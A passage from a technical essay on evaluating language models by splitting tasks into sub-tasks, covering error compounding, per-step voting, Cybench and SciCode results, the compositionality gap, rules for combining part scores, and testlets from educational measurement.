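Ordinary models followed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models, now two years old, write 60 solutions of varied length to each question in a set of hard mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. The largest model was as much as 40 percentage points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because 60 solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each, and the best of several small samples will look good partly by luck.

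*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared a model's different solutions to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest solution was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than one picked at random, and the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. The extra length may be a result of errors rather than their cause, since a model tends to write more after its reasoning goes wrong. However, *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that models solved a given question only when their reasoning was above a certain length.

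### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argued for splitting tasks as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would have essentially no chance of getting them all right.

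Their system used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

It managed this by voting on each move. The system collected answers from repeated calls until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

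1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.99, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. With a lead of three, the system would go wrong on about one move in a million and complete the puzzle 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. A puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger to be as reliable. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than this example assumes, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three was enough.

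Voting is cheapest with small steps, because votes count together only if they match exactly. If each call had to produce many moves, few replies would get every move right, and the wrong replies would differ from one another. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if p, the chance of getting a single move right, is 0.99 and the required lead in votes stays the same, the puzzle would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

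The experiment is consistent with there being a best number of steps, because voting makes errors at each step rarer and so raises that number. In the earlier illustration, reducing the hand-over risk c from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the best number from 10 to 1,000.

The Towers of Hanoi is an unusually good task for this method because the correct split is known. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance that each step would be one move. The next call needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move, so a correct hand-over loses nothing. Each step also has one correct answer, so a program can compare votes by exact match.

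A researched report has none of these advantages. Two good paragraphs will not match word for word, and a later section may need a detail nobody thought to pass on. If the plan is wrong, voting just makes the system follow it more reliably. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good split automatically, and whether some important tasks cannot be split this way. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also leaves the best sub-task size open and suggests it may depend on model size.

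Voting works only if the calls make different mistakes. If a model misreads a step in the same way every time, more votes won't correct the error. Anchan and Sen give an example in which a model fails 5.5% of the time and its repeated answers have a modest correlation of 0.12. More votes cannot bring its error rate below about 0.7% if the shared failures are of a simple kind, and the floor could be as high as 3.1%. Even at 0.7%, the model would complete a chain of 100 steps correctly only about half the time.

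Some moves in the Hanoi puzzle were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### Choosing the number of steps in a test

The product rule helps decide how long a chain to set. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right score almost the same on a single step, but over 100 steps they score 37% and 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the stronger model still scores 37%, while the weaker one almost always fails. A longer chain therefore separates strong models better, until it is so long that they all score close to zero.

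Splitting can also hide the difference between models. In the earlier illustration, suppose a stronger model has a difficulty a of 0.04 instead of 1, and the same hand-over risk. On the undivided task, it scores 95% and the weaker model 36%. Splitting the task into ten steps lowers the stronger model's score to 90% and raises the weaker model's to 82%, so the gap shrinks from 59 points to 8. Madhwal and colleagues' results on factual questions had a similar pattern.

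Splitting also tends to use more computation, which can improve results on its own. Santos gave a single agent the same number of tokens as one of the split systems. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower, but the margin of error for the difference included zero, so the extra tokens may account for the split system's whole advantage. Voting raises the same problem, because a score obtained with several votes per step reflects the whole system and its budget, not the split alone.

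These formulas don't apply to the number of criteria in a rubric, because splitting a rubric doesn't change an answer the model has already written, and most rubrics average the marks for their parts instead of multiplying them.

A designer could estimate the best number of steps for splitting a question by running the same tasks with, say, one, five and 20 steps. A small pilot would detect a large difference, such as 36% versus 78% in the illustration, but not a small one. It would take roughly 700 separate tasks for each version, or fewer if every version used the same tasks, to have a good chance of telling 83% from 77%, the gap in Santos's experiment.

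## What do results on sub-tasks show about the whole task?

A model's score on sub-tasks is usually a poor estimate of how often it would finish the whole task. One failed step can ruin the whole task, and dividing the task for the model gives it help it wouldn't otherwise have. To interpret the score, a tester has to know what that help was and which abilities the test no longer measures as a result.

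### Hints, plans and corrected errors

Suppose the original question is "How many years before the Empire State Building did the tallest structure in Paris open?" Sub-questions can help the model in three ways.

| Help | Example | Ability the score no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in the wording | A sub-question names the Eiffel Tower | Working out what the question refers to |
| A plan | The sub-questions ask for two dates and then the difference | Deciding which steps are needed, and in what order |
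| Correct intermediate results | The model answers 1887, but the next sub-question gives the date as 1889 | Getting the earlier steps right, or noticing a mistake in them |

A tester can add these kinds of help one at a time to see how much each contributes. On the 354 mathematics problems where a plan had raised the number one model solved from 96 to 123, Wang and colleagues also supplied the correct answers to the intermediate steps, and the model solved 140. When they gave it the right plan but wrong intermediate answers taken from other problems, it solved 119, which kept most of the gain from the plan. On the 38 AIME problems, adding the correct intermediate answers gave no improvement over the plan alone.

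The help made a much larger difference in a small trial on ten programming problems. Without help, 6.5% of attempts passed. A plan raised this to 41.2%, and a plan with working code for the intermediate steps raised it to 88.8%.

Testers sometimes supply correct intermediate results so that they can examine a late step even if the model would have failed an earlier one. One version of SciCode works this way. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents did markedly worse on the whole pipeline than on most of its single stages, and the researchers inserted correct data at two points to locate the failures.

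A model that does well from a correct starting point may still do badly when it starts from the results of its own earlier work. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports an example with a robot. Starting from carefully prepared positions, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials and opened doors in 7 of 7. The same skills became unreliable when the robot started from wherever the previous skill had left it.

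### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measured performance with and without sub-questions on 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In these competitions, teams look for weaknesses in practice systems and use them to recover a secret string, called the flag. The fastest human teams needed between two minutes and almost 25 hours per task. Many tasks were too hard for the AI agents of 2024, so the researchers split each task into two to seven sub-questions, 171 in total. The last sub-question always asks for the flag.

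They reported three measures:

- **Unguided success** is the share of tasks on which the agent finds the flag without seeing any sub-questions.
- **Guided success** is the share on which it finds the flag after receiving the earlier sub-questions in order.
- **Sub-task performance** is the share of all sub-questions it answers correctly.

One task involves a login page protected by one-time passwords. GPT-4o failed it without guidance, but with guidance it answered four of the five sub-questions correctly and found the flag. It therefore scored 0 for unguided success, 1 for guided success and 0.8 for sub-task performance. Its one wrong answer misidentified the file that contained a flaw, and the next sub-question named the right file. Prompts could also reveal the length of an answer by showing an asterisk for each missing character.

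The table gives the results for five of the eight models, with one attempt at each task.

| Model | Unguided success | Guided success | Sub-task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Across all eight models, guidance raised the number of flags found only from 31 to 35, out of a possible 320. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task only with guidance and two only without it. Its two success rates therefore differ by one task, or 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% both with and without guidance, while GPT-4o rose from 17.5% to 22.5% with guidance.

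The two modes also had different step limits, 15 for an unguided agent and five per sub-question for a guided one. On a task with five sub-questions, a guided agent could take 25 steps in total but only five on the last sub-question, which may contain most of the work. An unguided agent could divide its 15 steps freely. The sub-questions may also have led an agent away from an approach that would have worked. In both modes, the agent could see only the initial prompt and its last three exchanges.

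Guidance also helps little when an agent cannot carry out the suggested method. On the hardest task, the sub-questions pointed to the required technique, but no model managed to apply it.

The models' ranking on sub-tasks depends partly on how often each one answered. Zhang and colleagues found that o1-preview submitted an answer to 78% of the sub-questions and GPT-4o to 49%, though their submitted answers were about equally accurate, at 60% and 58%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's submitted answers were more accurate, at 69%, but it answered 63% of the sub-questions and finished slightly behind o1-preview.

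A model could answer most of the sub-questions and still not find the flag, as o1-preview did on two tasks where it answered four out of five correctly. On another task, GPT-4o found the flag after getting none of the four earlier sub-questions right. Its sub-task score was therefore only 20%, although it could also complete the task unguided.

Sub-task performance is still informative when most attempts at the whole task fail. It was above zero for 59% of model-task pairs, while unguided success was above zero for only about 10%.

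### Comparing 80% with 56%

By 2026 whole Cybench tasks had become too easy for the best models. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that the strongest models solved more than 80% of 33 whole challenges. The company therefore switched to the 171 guided sub-tasks, on which its strongest model, alias3-max, scored 56.1%.

In 2024, every model scored higher on sub-tasks than on whole tasks. The lower score on the smaller, guided parts in 2026 may not contradict this, because the 2026 figures differ in much more than how finely the tasks were split.

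| | Whole challenges | Guided sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 33 challenges | 171 sub-tasks from 40 challenges |
| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Limit | Hundreds of interactions per attempt | Five steps per sub-task |
| Help | None from sub-questions | Sub-questions, with the correct answer revealed after each |

The number of attempts alone could account for a large gap. If a model has a 42% chance of solving each challenge in one attempt, and attempts are independent, it has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.58³) of solving a given challenge at least once in three attempts. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

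Allowing more steps can also help. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 test by the US and UK AI safety institutes that allowed 100 steps and produced a score of 26.5% on Cybench, though it also used different agent software. Mayoral-Vilches also switched off extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering. This seems to have made little difference, since switching it on changed the scores of the two largest models tested this way by at most one sub-task.

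The new version therefore leaves more room for improvement, probably because of the tight budget rather than the finer split. Agents that work slowly or don't commit to an answer also score lower under a tight budget. The model Kolibri-1 left 117 of the 171 sub-tasks unanswered after five steps. Changing how the marking program extracted answers from Kolibri-1's replies raised the model's score from four sub-tasks to nine.

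### Most of the parts done, but not the task

Even without help, agents often complete most of a task's sub-tasks but still fail the whole task. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of office work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the sub-tasks but only 51.9% of the tasks.

If a task has six sub-tasks and an agent succeeds at each independently 89.7% of the time, it succeeds at all six 52% of the time (0.897⁶). A gap between sub-task and whole-task scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has trouble combining the steps. To show that it does, a tester would have to find a whole-task score clearly below the product of the sub-task success rates.

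*SkillHorizon* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested five models on tasks of increasing size. Among runs in which an agent met at least 80% of its local goals, 92.1% completed the whole task when the tasks were smallest, but only 65.7% did when they were largest. One reason is that the same percentage can leave more work unfinished on a larger task. An agent that meets 80% of its goals has one left if it started with five, but ten left if it started with 50.

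Another reason is that a correct result can be unusable in the next step. In one of the environments, agents passed on the exact output of a successful script, but the receiving system rejected it because it broke a business rule. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. A checker that compared each output with the script's result would have marked these steps correct.

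### Mathematical modelling contests

In a modelling contest, a team builds a mathematical model of an open-ended practical problem, solves it, and writes a report. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 problems from a Chinese contest for postgraduates. A language model drafted a list of sub-tasks for each problem, and experts revised it. The researchers used these lists both to instruct the models being tested and to mark their reports.

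One problem is tracking a moving target by radar. Its sub-tasks include cleaning up the measurements, estimating the target's position and speed, and matching each measurement to its target when there are several. Each model worked through the sub-tasks in order, and the system combined the results into a report. The marking criteria covered seven stages of every sub-task, from identifying the problem to analysing the results.

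The models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini, came close to expert level in understanding the problem. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for making assumptions and for building and solving the mathematical model, and typically 2 to 3 for writing code and validating results. Often the general approach was reasonable but the work was incomplete. For example, a report might include a plausible assumption that was never checked, or code that did not run.

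Larger models were better at understanding the problems, but the gains shrank as size increased. Scores for solving the model, writing code and analysing results hardly changed between Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models also rarely corrected weaknesses in their earlier work. The researchers could see this failure because each model had to continue from its own results. If they had supplied correct results after each sub-task, as in the guided version of Cybench, the scores would not have shown it.

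However, the models did not have to plan, because they were given the sub-tasks. A model did not have to work out that the radar problem requires sorting measurements by target, because that step was already on the list. Some of the high scores for understanding the problem may therefore reflect the experts' work. The low scores for code may also be out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier and current agents routinely run and repair their own programs.

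Liu and colleagues checked the automatic judge's marking against scores from three students who had won medals in modelling contests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their method scored 0.673, while a rubric that was the same for every problem scored 0.012. But the students used the same detailed criteria as the automatic judge, which gave their method an advantage.

### The compositionality gap

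Press and colleagues gave a name to one version of the difference between parts and whole in 2022. They asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that require two facts, and found that the models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures:

gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both facts right).

A model may correctly identify Hamlet as prince of Denmark and Copenhagen as the capital of Denmark, but answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

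According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), later research suggests that making models larger does not close the gap by itself, and that they usually fail on the second fact. One explanation concerns models that answer without writing out any steps. Such a model processes the question through a fixed series of layers, and it may identify Denmark only after the layers that could have looked up the capital.

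*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year.

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

The gap shrank with size in the Llama family, but it was no smaller in the instruction-trained 405-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion one. The reasoning models did better, presumably because they could write down the first fact before looking for the second, though o4-mini also differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

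Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small Llama model for signs of the intermediate fact. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. The model may have gone straight from the film to the year, so a correct answer to a combined question does not prove that the model took the intended steps.

A combined question can even be easier than its parts. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) joined conditions with "and" instead of chaining facts, and models did better on the combined questions than on the separate ones. This may be because a single condition can be enough to pick out the answer.

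The gap also depends on how testers decide that a model "knows" a fact. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time, at random. Even if it has just answered a question about each correctly, it will recall both in the combined question only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The gap would then be 36%, even though the model never makes a mistake combining them.

To screen out unreliable recall, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked about each fact in several ways and kept only the questions for which the model was right every time. This lowered the measured failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable recall explained only some of the measured failures.

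Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled the individual facts about equally well, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts. Each model was tested on only 17 to 25 of these questions. When questions combined six facts, every model tested failed at least two thirds of the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they failed a fifth to a third as often.

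The number of facts was a poor predictor of difficulty. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which event came next and 92.9% of questions that required ranking events. Tasks with the same number of sub-tasks can therefore differ greatly in how hard it is to combine the results.

The most recent measurement, a small one, is in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026). Three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters correctly answered at least 19 of 20 questions about each fact, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined the facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, from January, reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions whose sub-questions the models had answered correctly.

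Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of a composition gap for their mathematics problems. They counted a failure only if the model could solve each intermediate step alone but still failed the whole problem when given the plan and the correct intermediate answers. This happened on 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model. After they removed cases that another model had flagged as marking errors, the range was 24% to 37%. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set of problems, because the researchers had chosen problems that an 8-billion-parameter model failed as a whole even though it could solve the steps.

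Some of the remaining failures happened because the plan omitted a necessary step, but others happened even though no step was missing. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it still failed the problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts.

However, Wang and colleagues never tested the last step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. So in their results, a model that "can solve every step" has solved every step except the last, which combines the others. DEDC does test combining on its own, but on much shorter problems. The last step of a long problem may be the hardest, so a model that fails it may lack a skill that none of the sub-tasks tested.

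## How should results on the parts be combined into one score?

The rule for combining marks can change which model comes first, even if the marks stay the same. Suppose a task has n parts, and part k has weight wₖ and a result rₖ from 0 to 1. Designers can choose among five basic rules.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| All parts must pass | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where each r is 0 or 1 |
| Fraction passed | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n |
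| Weighted sum | (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) |
| Weighted tree | The weighted sum, applied to each group of parts and repeated up to the root |
| Weakest part | The smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ |

The fraction passed is the traditional raw score in educational testing, according to *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025), a teaching guide to test scores.

### Two models under five rules

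In an invented test, two models each prepare ten tax returns. Every return has four parts, and the table shows how many of the ten each model gets right.

| Part | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 10 | 8 |
| Total expenses | 10 | 8 |
| Tax due | 5 | 8 |
| Letter to the client | 10 | 8 |

Model B's failures are all on the same two returns. For the weighted sum, the designer gives the tax due a weight of 0.5, income and expenses 0.2 each, and the letter 0.1. The tree has two branches of equal weight, one for the three figures and one for the letter.

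| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts must pass | 50% | 80% | B |
| Fraction passed | 87.5% | 80% | A |
| Weighted sum | 75% | 80% | B |
| Weighted tree | 91.7% | 80% | A |
| Weakest part | 50% | 80% | B |

Model A does more of the work correctly, but it gets the most important figure wrong half the time. That figure makes up a quarter of the score under the fraction passed and half under the weighted sum.

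A weighted tree like PaperBench's is a weighted sum of its leaves, where each leaf's weight is the product of the shares on the path from the root to that leaf. In the tax example, the letter has a weight of 1/2 and each figure has a weight of 1/6, so the letter counts three times as much as the tax due. A designer who gave the letter its own branch just to keep the rubric tidy may not have intended this.

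The weakest-part score in the table is the lowest success rate of any part across all ten returns. If a tester instead takes the lowest pass/fail mark on each return, the result is the same as requiring every part to pass.

Suppose a third model, C, also gets each part right on eight returns, but its eight failures fall on eight different returns, so it completes only two of the ten. Requiring every part to pass gives C 20% and B 80%, while the other four rules give both models 80%. The product rule, which assumes that failures are independent, would give 41% (0.8⁴). Models with the same success rates on the parts can therefore have very different success rates on the whole task.

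### When strength can offset weakness

An average lets success on one part make up for failure on another. This is fair if each part is useful by itself, or if the parts are separate samples of the same ability. It is misleading if one failure spoils the rest. For example, a client cannot safely file a return with the wrong tax, however good the accompanying letter is.

Weights determine how much success on one part can make up for failure on another. If the figure for tax due has a weight of 0.5 and the letter has a weight of 0.1, five good letters make up for one wrong tax figure. A designer can check the weights by asking whether anyone who relies on the work would accept that trade. If nobody would, the designer can give a score of zero to any return with the wrong tax figure, and average the other parts only for returns that get it right.

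Weights can change which model ranks first. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend repairs for industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when the researchers weighted each correct answer by the money the repair was expected to save. Letting right answers offset wrong ones seems fair here, since a wrong recommendation for a boiler doesn't undo a right one for a chiller. The researchers conclude that a model one or two points less accurate may be the better one to use.

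They also compared averages that leave out the savings. Air handling units account for 58% of the questions, so a plain average mostly measures knowledge of those units. Averaging over the 16 equipment types instead lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.4% to 73.5%. It stayed in first place, but GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in second.

### SciCode

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a scientific programming benchmark that reports both the fraction of steps passed and the share of problems on which every step passes. Its 80 problems come mostly from scripts that scientists had written for their own research. The scientists divided the problems into 338 steps, as they would normally break up the work. A typical problem has three steps and the longest has 15.

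In one problem about light detectors, for example, one step calculates a detector's electrical capacitance and the next calculates its frequency limit. For each step, the model receives a description and the first lines of a Python function, and it writes the rest. A program then runs the function on test cases and compares the results with those of a reference solution. At least two scientists in the problem's field checked each problem, and one from another field checked that the instructions were clear.

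The model counts as solving a problem only if every step passes and the combined program also works. Tian and colleagues justify part of the benchmark's difficulty by its realism, and this rule is realistic because a simulation with one wrong function usually gives wrong results.

Testers can choose whether to supply background text, in which a scientist explains the relevant theory and formulas, and whether the model continues from reference code for earlier steps or from its own code. Tian and colleagues' standard setup has no background text and uses the model's own code, because this is closest to how scientists would use a model. In a separate test with reference code, three models generally did better on later steps when they were given more correct earlier steps. Performance fell when they were given more than nine, possibly because the prompts had become long.

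Fifteen problems were reserved for development, and models were tested on the other 65. In the standard setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.0% of the steps but solved only three of the 65 problems (4.6%). When given background text, it passed 35.4% of the steps and solved 12.3% of the problems.

### The audit

By July 2026, progress on SciCode seemed to have stopped. On a public leaderboard, the best models passed about 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 caused the marking program to reject correct work. They affected 155 of 287 steps and 58 of 64 problems. (The researchers dropped the remaining problem because it had no unique answer.)

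The light-detector problem had several defects. The instructions gave the charge of an electron as "×10⁻¹⁹", without the 1.6 in front. The formula for capacitance left out the detector's area. The background text also set a voltage to zero, even though the step takes that voltage as an input. A model that used the correct physics would get different numbers from the reference solution and fail.

In the most common type of defect, with 77 cases, the instructions left a choice open, such as whether to number items from 0 or 1, but the marking accepted only one option. Another 33 defects were wrong formulas or reference answers, and 22 were tests in which randomness made the marking unreliable, for instance because a model had to reproduce a particular sequence of random numbers. Recognising 150 of the 192 harmful defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, which helps explain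 why the original checks missed them.

Requiring every step to pass makes such defects much more damaging. They affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems, because one defective step can fail a whole problem. Some models still solved more than the six unaffected problems, since many defects rejected only some correct solutions and a model could happen to use the convention that the marking required.

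### The re-test

Hu and colleagues corrected the defects and tested twelve models on the original and corrected versions, with background text in both. The models passed 84–98% of steps on the corrected version, up from 45–60%, and solved 69–92% of problems, up from 9–27%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Problems, original | Problems, corrected |
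|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

The apparent limit on the models' ability was mostly a fault in the test. The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most problems on the original version but came sixth on the corrected one.

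The two scoring rules still give different rankings after the corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight more steps than Claude Fable 5 but solved two fewer problems. Most of the results come from a single run, so a gap of two problems could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues re-marked answers from the original test with the corrected tests to see how much of the improvement came from the marking alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview went from 130 steps passed to 160, and from six problems solved to 19. An increase of about a quarter in steps passed more than tripled the problems solved. GPT-5.5 went from 160 steps to 200, and from 13 problems to 25. When GPT-5.5 answered the corrected questions from scratch, it passed 273 steps and solved 58 problems. The clearer instructions probably account for most of that extra gain, though a new attempt can also differ by chance.

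Clearer instructions give the model information it previously had to guess, but Hu and colleagues argue that the science is as hard as before, because they added only what a well-defined problem needs. They also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient.

### Without the background text

The scores above still include a good deal of help. Hu and colleagues tested five models on the corrected problems without the background text.

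| Model | Steps, with text | Problems, with text | Steps, without | Problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 90.6% | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.2% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 90.2% | 78.1% | 68.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 83.7% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 40.6% |

The models lost 10 to 22 percentage points on steps and 20 to 36 on problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six more problems than Claude Opus 4.8 with the text, but four fewer without it.

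Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of the three strongest of these models passed only with the background text. Sometimes the text supplied a derivation that the models couldn't reliably reconstruct. In one problem about particles held by light, the three models produced three incompatible formulas without the text. In another, the instructions specified an unusual version of an equation, and without the text all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The text had repeated the unusual version where the models needed it.

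### Do the steps fail independently?

If steps failed independently, the product rule would predict the share of problems solved from the share of steps passed. The corrected benchmark has 287 steps in 64 problems, or about 4.5 per problem, so a model that passes a share p of the steps would solve about p^4.5 of the problems. The predictions in the table are new calculations from the percentages published by Hu and colleagues, who did not make this comparison.

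| Model | Steps failed | Problems failed | Problems solved, predicted | Problems solved, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 93% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 8 | 88% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 6 | 80% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 14 | 70% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 31 | 15 | 60% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 19 | 46% | 70.3% |

The predictions are close for the two models that passed the most steps and too low for the rest, but the close matches are weak evidence of independence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five steps, so its score had to be between 92%, if every failure was in a different problem, and 98%, if all five were in the same one.

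The other models' failures were clustered. Kimi K3 failed 31 steps, but these were in only 15 problems, about two in each. If the failures had been scattered at random, about 26 problems would have had at least one failed step.

Unequal problem lengths explain part of the gap. Long problems are likely to fail anyway, and short ones are easier to complete than the average length suggests. Suppose three quarters of the problems had three steps and the rest had nine, which keeps the average at 4.5. With Kimi K3's step rate of 89.2%, the prediction would be

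0.75 × 0.892³ + 0.25 × 0.892⁹ = 0.62,

or 62%, compared with 60% for problems of equal length. Even in the most extreme case, with three quarters of the problems having one step and the rest 15, the prediction would be only 71%. The observed score was 76.6%, so lengths alone cannot explain it. Chance typically moves a score on 64 problems by about six points, which could cover that last gap but would be a less likely explanation with realistic lengths.

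Clustering can occur because a model doesn't know the physics that a whole problem depends on, or because an early mistake carries forward. It isn't clear how much early mistakes contribute here. Hu and colleagues describe a setup in which a step can call the reference functions for earlier steps, which would limit the effect of earlier mistakes, but they also trace some failures to an earlier step.

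Technical faults can also cause clusters of failures. Hu and colleagues ran each solution with two versions of the scientific software and accepted a pass in either. Eight of GPT-5.5's steps passed only with the second version, and seven of those were in one problem. The first version lacked a plotting library, so every step of that problem failed before the model's code could run. With only the first version, this fault would have counted as seven failures under the fraction-passed rule, but as one failed problem if every step had to pass.

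### Linked questions in educational testing

Educational testers have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. Many of their methods assume local independence: among people with the same ability, success on one question says nothing about success on another. For two questions, this means that

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right)

at any given level of ability. Questions that break this condition have local dependence. Suppose a reading test has five questions about a passage on volcanoes. Two pupils may read equally well, but the one who knows about volcanoes will probably do better on all five.

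Wainer and Kiely (1987), in *Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed treating such a group of questions as a single unit, called a testlet. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) explain in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* that it would be wasteful to have someone read a long passage and answer only one question. But each further question tends to add less new information than the last. SciCode's problems are similar, since a model that has worked out the physics for one step can use it in the next. Such linked questions are also common in physics education, and Eaton, Frank and Willoughby (2020), in *Detecting the influence of item chaining on student responses*, studied them in two standard tests of students' understanding of force and motion.

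The US armed forces tried to avoid local dependence by changing the questions. Their aptitude test had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. For a computerised version, which needed independent questions, the designers cut the passages to about 120 words and asked one question about each. Scores on the new reading section correlated at only 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. The new section was also more closely related to vocabulary. Wainer and colleagues conclude that the change altered what the section measured. In their view, the designers should have kept the long passages and scored each set of questions as a testlet.

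A tester can add up the marks within each testlet and treat the total as one result. This keeps partial credit, unlike a rule that every part must pass. But it loses some information about which questions a person got right, as DeMars (2006) points out in *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests*. Other methods estimate the effect of each testlet separately.

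Ignoring the links between questions exaggerates a test's reliability (how consistently it ranks people) and makes the error bars too narrow, according to findings by Yen and several other researchers cited by DeMars. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) found that reliability was substantially overestimated on two reading tests, each with four testlets (groups of linked questions). The overestimate was smaller in DeMars's own simulations, which used groups of five questions.

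### How many parts' worth of information?

Statisticians who work on surveys have a simple formula for the loss of information. If N results fall into groups with an average of m results each, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then N results carry about as much information as

N / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

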